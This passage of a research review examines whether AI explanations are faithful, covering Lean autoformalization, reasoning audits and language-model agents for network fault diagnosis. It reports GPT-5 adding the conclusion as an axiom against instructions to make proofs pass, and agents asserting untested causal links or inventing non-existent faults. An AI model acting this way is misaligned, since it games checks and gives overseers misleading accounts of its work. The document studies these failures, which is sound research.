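2. Decision: applying the rule to the cat gives the goal, so Lean accepts the proof.
3. Retelling: the user reads, "Yes, because the cat is blue and anyone who is blue is nice."

If the language model reverses the rule by mistake, so that being nice implies being blue, Lean accepts the reversed rule, but the goal no longer follows and the system reports that the answer is uncertain. If the language model instead lists Nice(cat) among the facts, the proof takes one step and Lean accepts it, because Lean takes every declared axiom as given. The retelling can also give a reason that appears nowhere in the proof, such as "Because all cats are nice", and Lean can't catch this error because it never receives that sentence.

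Even the original translation involves a choice, because "someone" usually means a person, but the rule applies it to a cat. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) points out that an ambiguous sentence may have no single correct formal version.

Researchers in this field call a translation "faithful" if it preserves the meaning of the text, which is different from the faithfulness of an explanation. If a system takes its answer from the solver, the proof is a faithful account of how the system reached that answer, even if a mistranslation gave the solver the wrong problem.

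### Mistranslations that a proof checker accepts

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One plausible Lean version leaves out the condition that the set is not empty. This makes the statement false, because a function on an empty set has no maximum, but current translation programs accept it as valid output. In a pilot study on graduate-level analysis, 19 per cent of the formal statements from a leading translation program changed the meaning of the original.

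A translation can also misrepresent a proof by correcting its errors. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-6 turned an incorrect written proof into a correct Lean proof. Anyone who knew only that Lean had accepted the result might wrongly trust the written version. *FaithformBench* (2026) therefore requires a translator to keep invalid steps invalid, but notes that this is not enough. A program that turned every valid step into "0 = 0" and every invalid one into "0 = 1" would pass while preserving nothing else. A formal proof probably can't match a written one perfectly, since it has to fill gaps that the written proof leaves open, as *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) argues.

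A rejection is also imperfect evidence that a proof is wrong. In user studies of *LeanSide* (2026), a system that checks written proofs using Lean, experts judged 56 of 137 proofs fully correct, but the system marked 11 of those 56 as containing an error and four as incomplete.

Some translation errors are easy to detect. In *Faithful and Robust LLM-Driven Theorem Proving for NLI Explanations*, Quan, Valentino and colleagues (2025) have the prover try to derive "false" from the translated statements. If it succeeds, the statements contradict each other and any conclusion would follow from them. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translates statements into logic, back into words, and into logic again, then uses a solver to check whether the formal versions are equivalent. The reversed rule about the cat could pass both checks, because it contradicts nothing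 and an accurate translation back into words would describe the same reversed rule.

*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate written reasoning into the logic language Prolog in two independent ways. If the two versions disagree, the program treats the disagreement as a possible translation error before attributing it to the reasoning. The rate of Prolog syntax errors fell from 20.1 per cent to almost zero after three rounds of feedback, but this does not measure how often a well-formed translation differed in meaning from the text.

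### Translating and proving, together and apart

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut tested whether language models exploit the freedom to choose their own axioms. They defined "formalization gaming" as any inaccurate translation, whatever its cause, that lets a proof succeed when it would have failed with an accurate translation. They gave 303 logic problems to two models from 2025, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and ran every condition three times.

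In the first set-up, one model translated the problem and proved the result in a single pass. When free to choose its answer, it reported "uncertain" in 27 to 43 per cent of cases, and its definite answers were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time. The researchers also told the models which answer to prove, running each problem once for "true" and once for "false". An accurate translation should allow at most one of these proofs. The models mostly reported failure when the assigned answer was wrong. On the larger of the two problem sets, after the researchers removed eight faulty problems, both proofs succeeded for at most four problems in any condition.

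The researchers conclude that there was no systematic gaming. Another language model, acting as judge, found an accurate translation behind 95 of 124 wrong definite answers, but it missed six subtle errors in a sample of 50 cases that the researchers checked by hand. In one problem, it did not notice that DeepSeek-R1 had translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. Inaccurate translations may therefore be more common than the judge's count.

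In the second set-up, the model first wrote only the translation. In a separate stage, it received the translation and the original text and had to write the proof without changing the axioms. Accuracy was 59 to 76 per cent, compared with 70 to 87 per cent in the single pass, and the two models made errors in different places.

GPT-5 added axioms during the proof stage in 107 of 909 runs, despite being instructed not to. The researchers analysed 105 of these cases and found that in 59 the new axiom was the conclusion itself. DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once. Its errors were in the translation, and comparing the two stages could not reveal them.

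In one problem that shows both patterns, the premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion to be judged is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics. GPT-5 accurately translated the premise as a statement about Tokyo, but then had no rule connecting Tokyo with the last summer Olympics. It added the conclusion as an axiom and Lean accepted the proof, but GPT-5 still answered "uncertain". DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last summer Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion and skipped the only inference the problem required. Lean accepted the one-line proof, and DeepSeek-R1's answer, "true", matched the reference answer.

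Separating the stages may have caused some of the trouble, because the second stage could not send a poor translation back for correction. GPT-5 tended to make its additions after failed proof attempts. Answers also became less stable. On the larger problem set, about 70 per cent of problems got the same answer in all three runs, compared with at least 92 per cent in the single pass. The sentence "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" was translated as a claim about at least one person in one run and about everyone in another.

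### Correct steps that may not have produced the answer

A theorem prover can also check reasoning that a language model has written in ordinary prose. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, trained the small model Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on logic puzzles. Each puzzle lists facts and rules about invented properties and offers four statements, exactly one of which follows. The reward was 1 for the right answer in the required format and 0 otherwise, regardless of whether the steps were sound. For comparison, the researchers trained another copy to imitate correct proofs.

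They then ran each model four times on 500 new puzzles and audited the runs that ended in the right answer. A program extracted every plain assertion, such as "Alice is a mammal", and a theorem prover checked whether the puzzle's facts and rules entailed each one.

| | Trained on final answers | Trained on proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct runs, out of 2,000 | 1,768 | 1,941 |
| Assertions per run | 50.5 | 6.6 |
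| Assertions that the puzzle entails | 94.6% | 98.2% |
| Runs in which earlier assertions entail the answer | 89.4% | 97.7% |

The model trained on final answers wrote about 89,000 assertions, and the great majority were correct although no reward had depended on them. It wrote far more assertions than the model trained on proofs, so the gap in unsupported assertions is larger per run than in percentage terms. The model trained on final answers made about 2.7 unsupported assertions per run, compared with about 0.1 for the model trained on proofs.

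An entailed step is correct, but the model may not have used it to reach its answer. Suppose a puzzle says that Alice has fur and is a vertebrate, that furry vertebrates are mammals, and that no mammal is a bird. "Alice is a mammal" is entailed whether the model used it to conclude "Alice is not a bird" or chose that answer first and added the argument afterwards. "Alice has fur" would be entailed even if the correct answer were about someone else. The prover checks each sentence against the puzzle without examining the network, so the audit measures only correctness.

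The last row of the table reports a stricter test, which checks whether the written argument supports the answer. Wang and colleagues regard the 10.6 per cent of runs that failed as an upper limit on bad arguments, because a model can fail this test while reasoning validly, either by ruling out the other three statements or by skipping a step. The test does not show whether the model relied on its argument, which would require an intervention like that of Ye and colleagues. The audit also leaves out the 232 runs that ended in a wrong answer, where unsound steps are probably more common.

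Training on proofs produced cleaner arguments but lowered the model's average score on eight mathematics and science benchmarks from 49.4 to 24.1 per cent. The average for the model trained on final answers rose to 55.7 per cent.

### Verifier results in the activations but not in the prose

Another approach is to train a model's internal activations to agree with a verifier, a program that can check the model's claims. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, had small language models write a rationale followed by a structured claim. During training, a simple classifier predicted the verifier's result from the model's activations, averaged over the rationale. Training penalised wrong predictions, which pushed the model to store the result in those activations.

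In one experiment, the models described computer code, and the claims covered properties such as how running time grows with the length of the input. The classifier recovered the verifier's results with an average accuracy of 98.6 per cent, compared with 28.6 per cent without the penalty. In a follow-up experiment with GPT-2, the classifier's accuracy reached 100 per cent, but the model's prose could still be wrong. Given a sorting program whose running time grows with the square of the list's length, the model made a correct structured claim but wrote in its prose that the program "computes the sum of a list with a single pass" and gave the wrong running time. The prose gave the right running time in only about 18 per cent of the examples the researchers reviewed, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing among the three options.

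The penalty acts on activations and does not reward the model for choosing accurate words. Multiplying its weight by up to 10,000 did not improve the prose. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on code paired with mismatched explanations, so the experiment provides little evidence about how often ordinary models write unrelated prose. It does show that a classifier can recover the correct result from a rationale's activations even when the rationale is wrong.

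A second experiment shows that such a classifier may detect what the rationale says about a proof rather than whether the proof is correct. The researchers paired correct Lean proofs with rationales that said the proof failed, and broken proofs with rationales that said it worked. A classifier that had learned to predict Lean's verdict from the rationale's activations followed the rationale every time and the proof only 1 per cent of the time.

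### Text that cannot add a step

Restricting what the retelling may mention can make it safer. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) trains a neural network to describe certificates, the records that a verification program produces to support its verdict. The certificate must support every factual claim in the description. The network still learns what to leave out, so a description could meet this standard and omit something essential.

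Moxia, a system for mathematical questions, takes the language model out of the retelling altogether. Bruno (2026), in *Moxia*, gives the example of seven people sitting at a round table, where no two of Pierre, Rosa and Thomas may be neighbours. The language model writes only the type of problem and two numbers, n=7 and k=3. An ordinary program called a handler then computes the number of seatings:

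1. It seats the four other people around the table, which can happen in 3! = 6 ways and leaves four gaps.
2. It puts the three named people into different gaps, which can happen in 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 ways.
3. It multiplies the two numbers to get 144.

The handler records these steps, and a separate program turns the record into sentences. That program contains no language model and has no access to the question, so it cannot add a step that is not in the record.

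The record still depends on the people who programmed it. Moxia's developer added derivations to the handlers so that they could not change the answers, which means a derivation can differ from the steps that produced the answer. In seven cases, a handler answered correctly but its derivation code declined the problem, and Moxia reported that no explanation was available. Moxia therefore offers a stronger guarantee that no language model invents a step than that the record lists exactly the steps that produced the answer.

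On the 5,000 test problems of the MATH benchmark, Moxia answered 4,780 correctly and declined the other 220. Of the correct answers, 4,770 came with a derivation and 3,142 with a theorem that compiled in Lean. When Bruno first compiled the theorems, seven failed. Two of those were false statements attached to correct answers; one was missing a coefficient and the other used a vector taken from the wrong place. Bruno repaired all seven before releasing the results. A theorem that compiles proves only that the answer follows from the language model's transcription.

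Moxia has 5,741 routes, most each written for a single form of problem, and it declines a problem if no route fits. Bruno designed the routes using the benchmark's test problems as well as its training problems, so the 95.6 per cent success rate measures how much of MATH the routes cover, not how well Moxia handles new kinds of question. A few general-purpose routes supplied 35 per cent of the correct answers at the easiest level but only 5 per cent at the hardest, where solving more problems depends on someone writing more routes.

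Moxia is also less reliable on problems outside MATH. On GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems, it answered 1,100 of 1,319 questions and got 171 of those wrong. On a harder version, 31.6 per cent of its answers were wrong. Bruno explains that when the language model turns a word problem into plausible but incorrect equations, the handler solves them correctly and cannot detect the mistake. The derivation can then accurately describe how Moxia solved the wrong problem. Moxia displays the transcription, so the user has a chance to notice the mistake. For the seating question, the user only has to check the problem type and two numbers, but for a longer word problem they have to work out whether a set of equations matches the story.

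## Language-model agents that diagnose network and cloud faults

A user can check Moxia's transcription of a short question, but the operator of a failing network has thousands of alarms, log lines and measurements, too many to check this way. Researchers have built language-model agents that search this data, name the fault and explain how it caused the failure. Most tests compare these explanations with what happened in the network or with the evidence the agent collected, so they don't establish whether an explanation describes how the agent reached its diagnosis.

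### From alarms to an account

A typical cloud application consists of dozens of small programs, called services, that send one another requests. They produce three main kinds of data. Logs are lines of text about events, metrics are measurements such as processor load, and traces record the route of a request through the services. When one service fails, the services that depend on it slow down or return errors, so the alarm may sound several services away from the root cause. The route from the root cause to the alarm is called the fault propagation path.

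Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, ask an agent for three ranked hypotheses, each with a faulty component, a fault type, a propagation path and a written justification. In model-based diagnosis, every suspected fault follows from a description of the system. A language model can also draw on anything it learned in training, and its justification may omit that knowledge.

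Older benchmarks label only the faulty component. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) argues that such labels cannot distinguish reasoning based on evidence from "keyword luck". An agent might name the storage service, for instance, only because the word "storage" appears in many error messages. For one of its data sets, which has 400 faults, the benchmark therefore also scores agents on whether their reasoning covers the key evidence in each kind of data.

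### TeleLogs and the reward for a right answer

Sana, Piovesan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Language Models for Root Cause Analysis in 5G Wireless Networks*, train models to diagnose slow mobile connections. Their data set, TeleLogs, simulates drives through an area with 5G coverage, during which a device in the car measures its connection. When the download speed falls below 600 megabits per second, the model must choose from eight causes, such as driving faster than 40 kilometres an hour or an antenna tilted too far down. It receives the measurements and antenna settings as text and writes out its reasoning before it answers.

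In the first of two training stages, the model imitates expert-style worked solutions written by other language models. Two models solve each problem, either by ruling out causes one at a time or by assuming each cause in turn and looking for a contradiction. A third model picks one solution and, if the answer is right, rewrites it under fixed headings. The rewriting removes backtracking and repeated checks, so the examples omit some of the reasoning that led to the answer.

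The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model makes eight attempts at each problem and earns 1 for the right cause and 0 otherwise. The credit for an attempt is

(its reward − average reward of the eight) ÷ standard deviation of the eight rewards

If two attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt gets a credit of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Every piece of text in an attempt gets the same credit, so a false step in a right attempt gets as much credit as a sound one.

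Sana and colleagues give an example in which their largest trained model attributes a fault to a late switch between two cells (the areas that antennas serve). Its explanation describes the second cell as about ten times as fast as the first, but by the model's own figures it was at least 26 times as fast. Those figures are 0.14 and 13.23 megabits per second for the first cell and at least 346.52 for the second. The reward depends only on the number identifying the chosen cause, so it would not penalise this mistake.

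| Training of the largest model (32 billion parameters) | Right cause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.85% |
| Imitation only | 49.45% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 91.32% |
| Both | 95.86% |

For this model, a reward that ignores the content of the reasoning produced most of the gain on its own. The smallest model scored under 20 per cent after either stage alone and 87.56 per cent after both, according to the main results table (the text gives 80.41).

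Sana and colleagues also changed the numbering of the causes, the order of the tables and other superficial details. The largest model still scored 93.23 per cent, while the two smaller ones fell by 9 and 12 percentage points, to 78 and 76 per cent. They conclude that the models are learning "robust causal reasoning strategies". The result rules out memorised positions as the main explanation, at least for the largest model, but it does not show that the model used the reasoning it wrote.

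High accuracy on TeleLogs does not require written reasoning. In *PropLLM*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested AERCA, which infers causal links from measurements without a language model, on the same data. AERCA's first choice was right 88.2 per cent of the time.

The written steps may still be mostly sound. Wang and colleagues also rewarded their logic-puzzle model only for its answers, yet about 95 per cent of its assertions followed from the puzzle. A program could do a similar audit of TeleLogs fairly easily by comparing each quoted speed or angle with the tables, but Sana and colleagues report only scores for the final answer.

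### Scoring the route of a fault

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, examine the account as well as the answer. They ran ten combinations of agent program and language model on 500 faults from RCABench, a benchmark in which experimenters deliberately break parts of a train-booking application. This gave 5,000 runs. RCABench records which service the experimenters broke but not how the fault spread, so the researchers reconstructed the path for every case:

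1. They looked up which service the experimenters had broken, and when.
2. They compared traces, metrics and logs from before and after the fault to find the affected services.
3. They drew an arrow from one service to another where a call or a shared physical resource connected them and the data showed the fault's effect.

Two reviewers then independently accepted or rejected each proposed graph. They agreed in 97.4 per cent of cases, but they would have agreed in about 94 per cent by chance, because each accepted almost 97 per cent of the graphs. The reference path is therefore a careful inference from known facts, not a direct record of how the fault spread.

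At the end of a run, the agent reports its own graph. With V for the services in the agent's graph, E for its arrows, and V* and E* for those in the reference graph, the scores are

node F1 = 2 |V ∩ V*| ÷ (|V| + |V*|)

edge F1 = 2 |E ∩ E*| ÷ (|E| + |E*|)

Suppose a fault spreads from storage to orders, from orders to payments, and from payments to the website. An agent correctly blames storage, but its graph shows storage disrupting each of the other three services directly. The graph names all four services, so its node score is 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 4) = 1. Only the arrow from storage to orders is right, so its edge score is 2 × 1 ÷ (3 + 3) = 0.33. An operator who trusted this graph might try to repair the link between storage and the website, although that link had nothing to do with the fault.

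The table shows some of the results. The node and edge scores cover only the runs in which the agent named the right root cause.

| Agent program and model | Right root cause | Node F1 | Edge F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mABC, Qwen 3.5 Plus | 42.6% | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Claude Code, Qwen 3.5 Plus | 79.6% | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Qwen 3.5 Plus | 79.2% | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| ThinkDepth.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0% | 0.82 | 0.67 |

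Even when the diagnosis was right, no combination of agent and model had an average edge score above 0.67. Switching ThinkDepth.ai from Qwen to Sonnet raised its diagnostic accuracy by 10.8 percentage points but barely improved its graphs of how the fault spread.

The edge score measures whether the agent's graph is correct, and it is an imperfect guide even to what the agent investigated. The agent draws the graph in response to a final prompt and may include arrows it never checked. It could guess much of the path from knowing which services normally call one another, or it could investigate thoroughly and then summarise badly.

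Lu and colleagues get closer to how the agent works by comparing successive queries. They checked whether each round of queries followed up on the relevant services that the previous round's results had revealed. Sonnet did so, at least in part, in 54.3 per cent of rounds, compared with 24.9 per cent for Qwen. This suggests that evidence guided Sonnet's search more often. But the measure is observational, so an agent that had already planned to query a service would get the same credit.

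### Right service, unsupported path

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, found a similar gap with 11 language models and 500 faults. They also used deliberately introduced faults, which let them start from the known cause and verify its effects step by step. On average, the models named at least one correct root-cause service in 76.0 per cent of cases, but they also connected that service to the symptom by a verified path in only 61.5 per cent. About a fifth of the diagnoses that named a correct service therefore lacked a verified path. The models found the exact set of root causes in 20.7 per cent of cases.

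Fang and colleagues call it an "ungrounded diagnosis" when an agent names the correct service without giving such a path. The term describes the agent's explanation better than it describes how the agent reached the diagnosis, because an agent might find the service through good evidence and then describe the path wrongly, or guess the service and then reconstruct a verified path from its knowledge of the system. The two studies share several researchers, so their agreement is not fully independent.

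Results depend heavily on how strictly researchers define a good path. Riddell and colleagues count a path as valid if it is a possible route through a map of the system, whether or not the fault took it. They ran 48,000 diagnoses with six open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. In one set-up, ReAct, the model alternates between written reasoning and calls to tools. On the harder of two data sets, Llama 3.3 with ReAct had a valid path among its three hypotheses 73 per cent of the time, but the right component and fault type in only 1.7 per cent of cases. By contrast, on the easier data set, the small model Qwen 3 4B had a valid path in 2 per cent of cases and the right diagnosis in 29 per cent. It used its tools to explore the map in less than a quarter of its ReAct runs, so it often had to guess the path.

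*DataTrace* (2026) also separates lucky guesses from supported diagnoses, for faults in data pipelines. It scores how much of the true path an agent covered and how much of the reference reasoning it recovered, and uses these scores in training. This may well produce better explanations, but as with the driving models trained on consistent reasoning, an agent can learn to write a better explanation without relying on it more.

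### How wrong diagnoses arise

To find out why diagnoses fail, two members of Lu's team read all 154 runs in which ThinkDepth.ai named the wrong root cause. They sorted the errors into three families: evidence the agent never gathered, evidence it misread, and reasoning that did not depend on evidence. A run could contain several errors, and the two readers agreed on the full set for 144 of the runs. The table lists some common errors.

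| Error | Sonnet (50 runs) | Qwen (104 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed that one service affected another without testing the link | 54.0% | 68.3% |
| Did not check resources or restarts of specific components | 34.0% | 63.5% |
| Treated silence or missing data as a sign of health | 30.0% | 44.2% |
| Misread which side of a call was at fault | 86.0% | 61.5% |
| Kept an early guess despite conflicting evidence | 28.0% | 34.6% |
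| Invented a kind of cause outside the permitted list | 82.0% | 20.2% |

The first error is the most relevant to explanations because it puts a causal claim that the agent never tested into the account. Such a claim can be true, and these errors do not always lead to a wrong answer. On a second benchmark, runs with correct diagnoses contained an average of 0.71 different errors, compared with 3.29 for runs with wrong ones. An operator who checks only the named service would miss the errors in the runs with correct diagnoses.

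Lu and colleagues used the list to build DiagGuard, a set of prompts and tools that profiles the available data before the agent's first query, tells the agent which checks to make, and has it reconcile its draft answer with the evidence. Accuracy rose in all 14 combinations they tried, by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points. Untested links became less common, falling from 57.3 to 44.7 per cent of runs on the second benchmark, but misreadings of which side was at fault did not.

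The extra computation does not seem to explain the gain. In one comparison, a version with only the checking prompts used more tokens than the full system but gained 4.1 points instead of 9.0. Since DiagGuard changes how the agent investigates, these results are good evidence that the investigation affects the diagnosis, but they do not show that the final account describes the investigation accurately.

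### Finding faults in healthy networks

Unlike all the benchmarks so far, *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) does not assume that something is broken. It gives agents written complaints from imaginary users about small emulated networks, in which each device is a container (an isolated software environment) that runs real networking software. In 72 of the 200 scenarios, the network is healthy and the complaint is wrong. For example, a user might report that a connection keeps dropping when it is stable, and the right answer is that there is no fault.

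A language model, GPT-5 mini, graded the agents' reasoning from 0 to 10 on each of three criteria: whether observations supported the claims, whether the conclusions followed, and whether the diagnosis covered the essential points. The reasoning score is the sum of the three grades divided by 30. The table covers the healthy networks, with three attempts at each.

| Agent | Reported a fault that did not exist | Reasoning score |
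|---|---|---|
| SADE | 24% (51 of 210 answered runs) | 0.933 |
| ReAct | 16% (33 of 209) | 0.845 |
| Claude Code | 11% (21 of 198) | 0.892 |

SADE, which several of the same researchers had built, had the best reasoning score and the most false alarms. It uses the same language model as Claude Code but adds playbooks for different families of fault. Tseng and colleagues suggest that the playbooks give it more ways to find something it can report as a cause. The agents usually disproved the user's complaint correctly, but then kept looking until they found a harmless feature of the network and presented it as the cause.

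The score of 0.933 is an average over right and wrong answers, and SADE's good reasoning was probably not confined to the runs in which it found no fault. Even if all 159 of those runs had scored a perfect 1, the 51 false alarms would still need an average of about 0.72 to produce the overall figure. The grader therefore gave the false alarms fairly high marks, even though it had the right answer.

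Such an account can cite real observations and still give the wrong diagnosis. It may even be faithful, if the agent did blame the harmless feature for the reasons it gave. The program with the missing cable failed in a similar way, because every step was valid but the true explanation was not among its options. The agent here could report a healthy network but lacked a good rule for when to do so.

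Tseng and colleagues also rewrote each false complaint in several styles while leaving the network unchanged. When a non-technical user confidently blamed a specific part, the agents reported a non-existent fault in 16 per cent of answered runs. The rate rose to 35 per cent when the user sounded unsure about the cause, and to 47 per cent when the complaint also omitted addresses and device names. Claude Code's rates in these three conditions were 7, 51 and 74 per cent, and in the last two it ran out of turns before answering in almost half its runs. The agents did better with confident false claims, apparently because they could test and reject them.

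### Editing the evidence and the reasoning

The rewritten complaints show that wording influenced the diagnosis, so an account that cites only network measurements leaves out part of the cause. Tseng and colleagues did not check whether the agent's accounts mentioned the complaint's wording. The wording may also have worked indirectly, by changing which devices the agent examined, in which case the measurements it cited could still be its immediate reasons. One could separate these effects by giving the agent a fixed set of measurements and changing only the complaint.

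A fuller test of faithfulness would change the things that the account presents as reasons. Suppose an agent writes, "Storage reported disk errors at 10:02 and orders began to time out at 10:03, so storage is the root cause." A tester could make three changes, each in a separate run:

1. Replace the storage service's data with data from a quiet hour. If the agent still blames storage, the disk errors were not necessary for its diagnosis.
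2. Leave the storage data alone and replace data that the account does not mention, such as the metrics for payments. If the diagnosis changes, the account has left out something that mattered.
3. Keep all the data, change "storage" to "payments" in the written reasoning, and let the agent finish without further queries. If it still blames storage, the diagnosis did not depend on that part of the text.

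Ye and colleagues made changes of the third kind to answers about logic problems. The results of such changes would need careful interpretation in a network too. If signs of the disk errors appeared in both logs and metrics, an agent could lose either source and still give the same diagnosis. The edited data may also describe an impossible situation, such as orders timing out for no reason, like a blurred ball in Pong. Emulated networks partly solve this, because the tester can repair the disk and let the software produce new, consistent data. But the repair also changes all the downstream symptoms, so the tester can't tell which of them the agent used.

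Riddell and colleagues made a rough version of the first two changes by withholding all the alerts from logs, metrics or traces. Without metric alerts, the agents found the faulty component less often, typically by 7 to 15 percentage points. Without trace alerts, they often did better, perhaps because those alerts were numerous and distracting. These results show which kinds of data the agents depended on overall, but they do not test individual accounts, because the researchers withheld the same data whether or not the agent had cited it, and measured accuracy instead of whether each diagnosis changed.

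TeleLogs would be an easier place to start, since each problem fits into one prompt. In the printed example, the model rules out driving speed because the car never exceeded 34 kilometres an hour. If that was its reason, raising the speeds in the table to 50 should at least change its reasoning about speed. Sana and colleagues' randomised test changed only details that should not affect the answer, but a faithfulness test would also have to change the details the model gives as its reasons.

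### Accounts built from checked links

Some designs try to tie explanations to evidence from the start. *EviRCA* (2026) has an ordinary program detect anomalies and extract the evidence, and leaves only the final reasoning to the language model. This gives a clear record of what evidence the model received, but not of which parts it used.

PropLLM traces faults backwards through a network one device at a time. Wu and colleagues tested it mainly on a real Wi-Fi installation with 21 devices and 11 types of fault. At each step, PropLLM retrieves the current device's connections and settings, along with past faults that had similar alerts. In one example, two laptops or phones had slow connections. PropLLM moved to their shared access point and found that it was resending data 3.2 times as often as normal although the signal strength was fine, which pointed to devices transmitting over one another.

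PropLLM then checks each claim in its written account. The devices must be connected, the events must be in the right order, and past cases must contain a precedent. If a claim fails, the system regenerates the text. Wu and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 6.3 per cent, compared with 18.3 per cent when the system retrieved all its facts at once, but they do not define the rate. The checks still allow some false claims, because two connected devices can fail one after the other for unrelated reasons.

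A more serious problem for faithfulness is that the account does not produce the diagnosis. A classification head, which is a separate output of the network, chooses the type of fault, while the language model generates the account. Both draw on the same internal activations, so their agreement may not be a coincidence. But rewriting a rejected account could make it more accurate without changing how the system chose the fault.

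In Wu and colleagues' tests, PropLLM identified the right device in 74.8 per cent of 118 cases, and it named the right type of fault in 97.7 per cent of those. When it traced the fault to the wrong device, it still named the right type 70 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues infer that finding the device drives the choice of type, but difficult cases could also cause both kinds of error. In the 70 per cent, the system evidently did not need a correct trace to choose the right type.

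The design also restricts which explanations are possible. In the Wi-Fi version, an attention mask lets each device draw information only from devices that are at least as close to the access point and raised their first alert no later than it did. This helps when faults spread outwards from the access point. But if a fault began in a laptop and then overloaded the access point, the mask would stop the access point from drawing information from the laptop.

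QoEReasoner, which Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *QoEReasoner*, built for mobile networks, gives checked links a larger role in the diagnosis. (QoE stands for quality of experience.) It keeps a bank of past faults with causal chains that experts have approved, for example from interference to a poor signal, then to repeated transmissions and a slow connection. For a new fault, it works as follows:

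1. Ordinary programs turn the measurements into short descriptions of trends and abnormal values.
2. A separate trained model predicts the category of the root cause, and the system retrieves chains from similar past cases, favouring that category.
3. For each link in a chain, the system looks up which measurements the link should affect and compares them with the actual ones.
4. It combines the results of these checks with the similarity of the past case, and ranks the chains.
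5. A language model writes a report from the findings.

Because the checks affect the ranking, a failed link can change the diagnosis and not just the wording of the report. The links are therefore more likely than PropLLM's checked claims to be the system's real reasons, though they are only some of them. For example, if similarity and verification count equally, a chain that scores 0.9 for similarity and 0.6 for verification averages 0.75 and ranks above one that scores 0.5 and 0.8, which averages 0.65. The report could list the winning chain's verified links accurately but omit that another chain fitted the measurements better.

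The predicted category also influences the diagnosis, but the links do not show this. It helps determine which chains the system considers, and Li and colleagues describe the model that predicts it as a black box. A more faithful report would include the predicted category and both scores for the leading chains. An engineer could then change the category, keep the measurements the same, and see whether the system still reached the same root cause.
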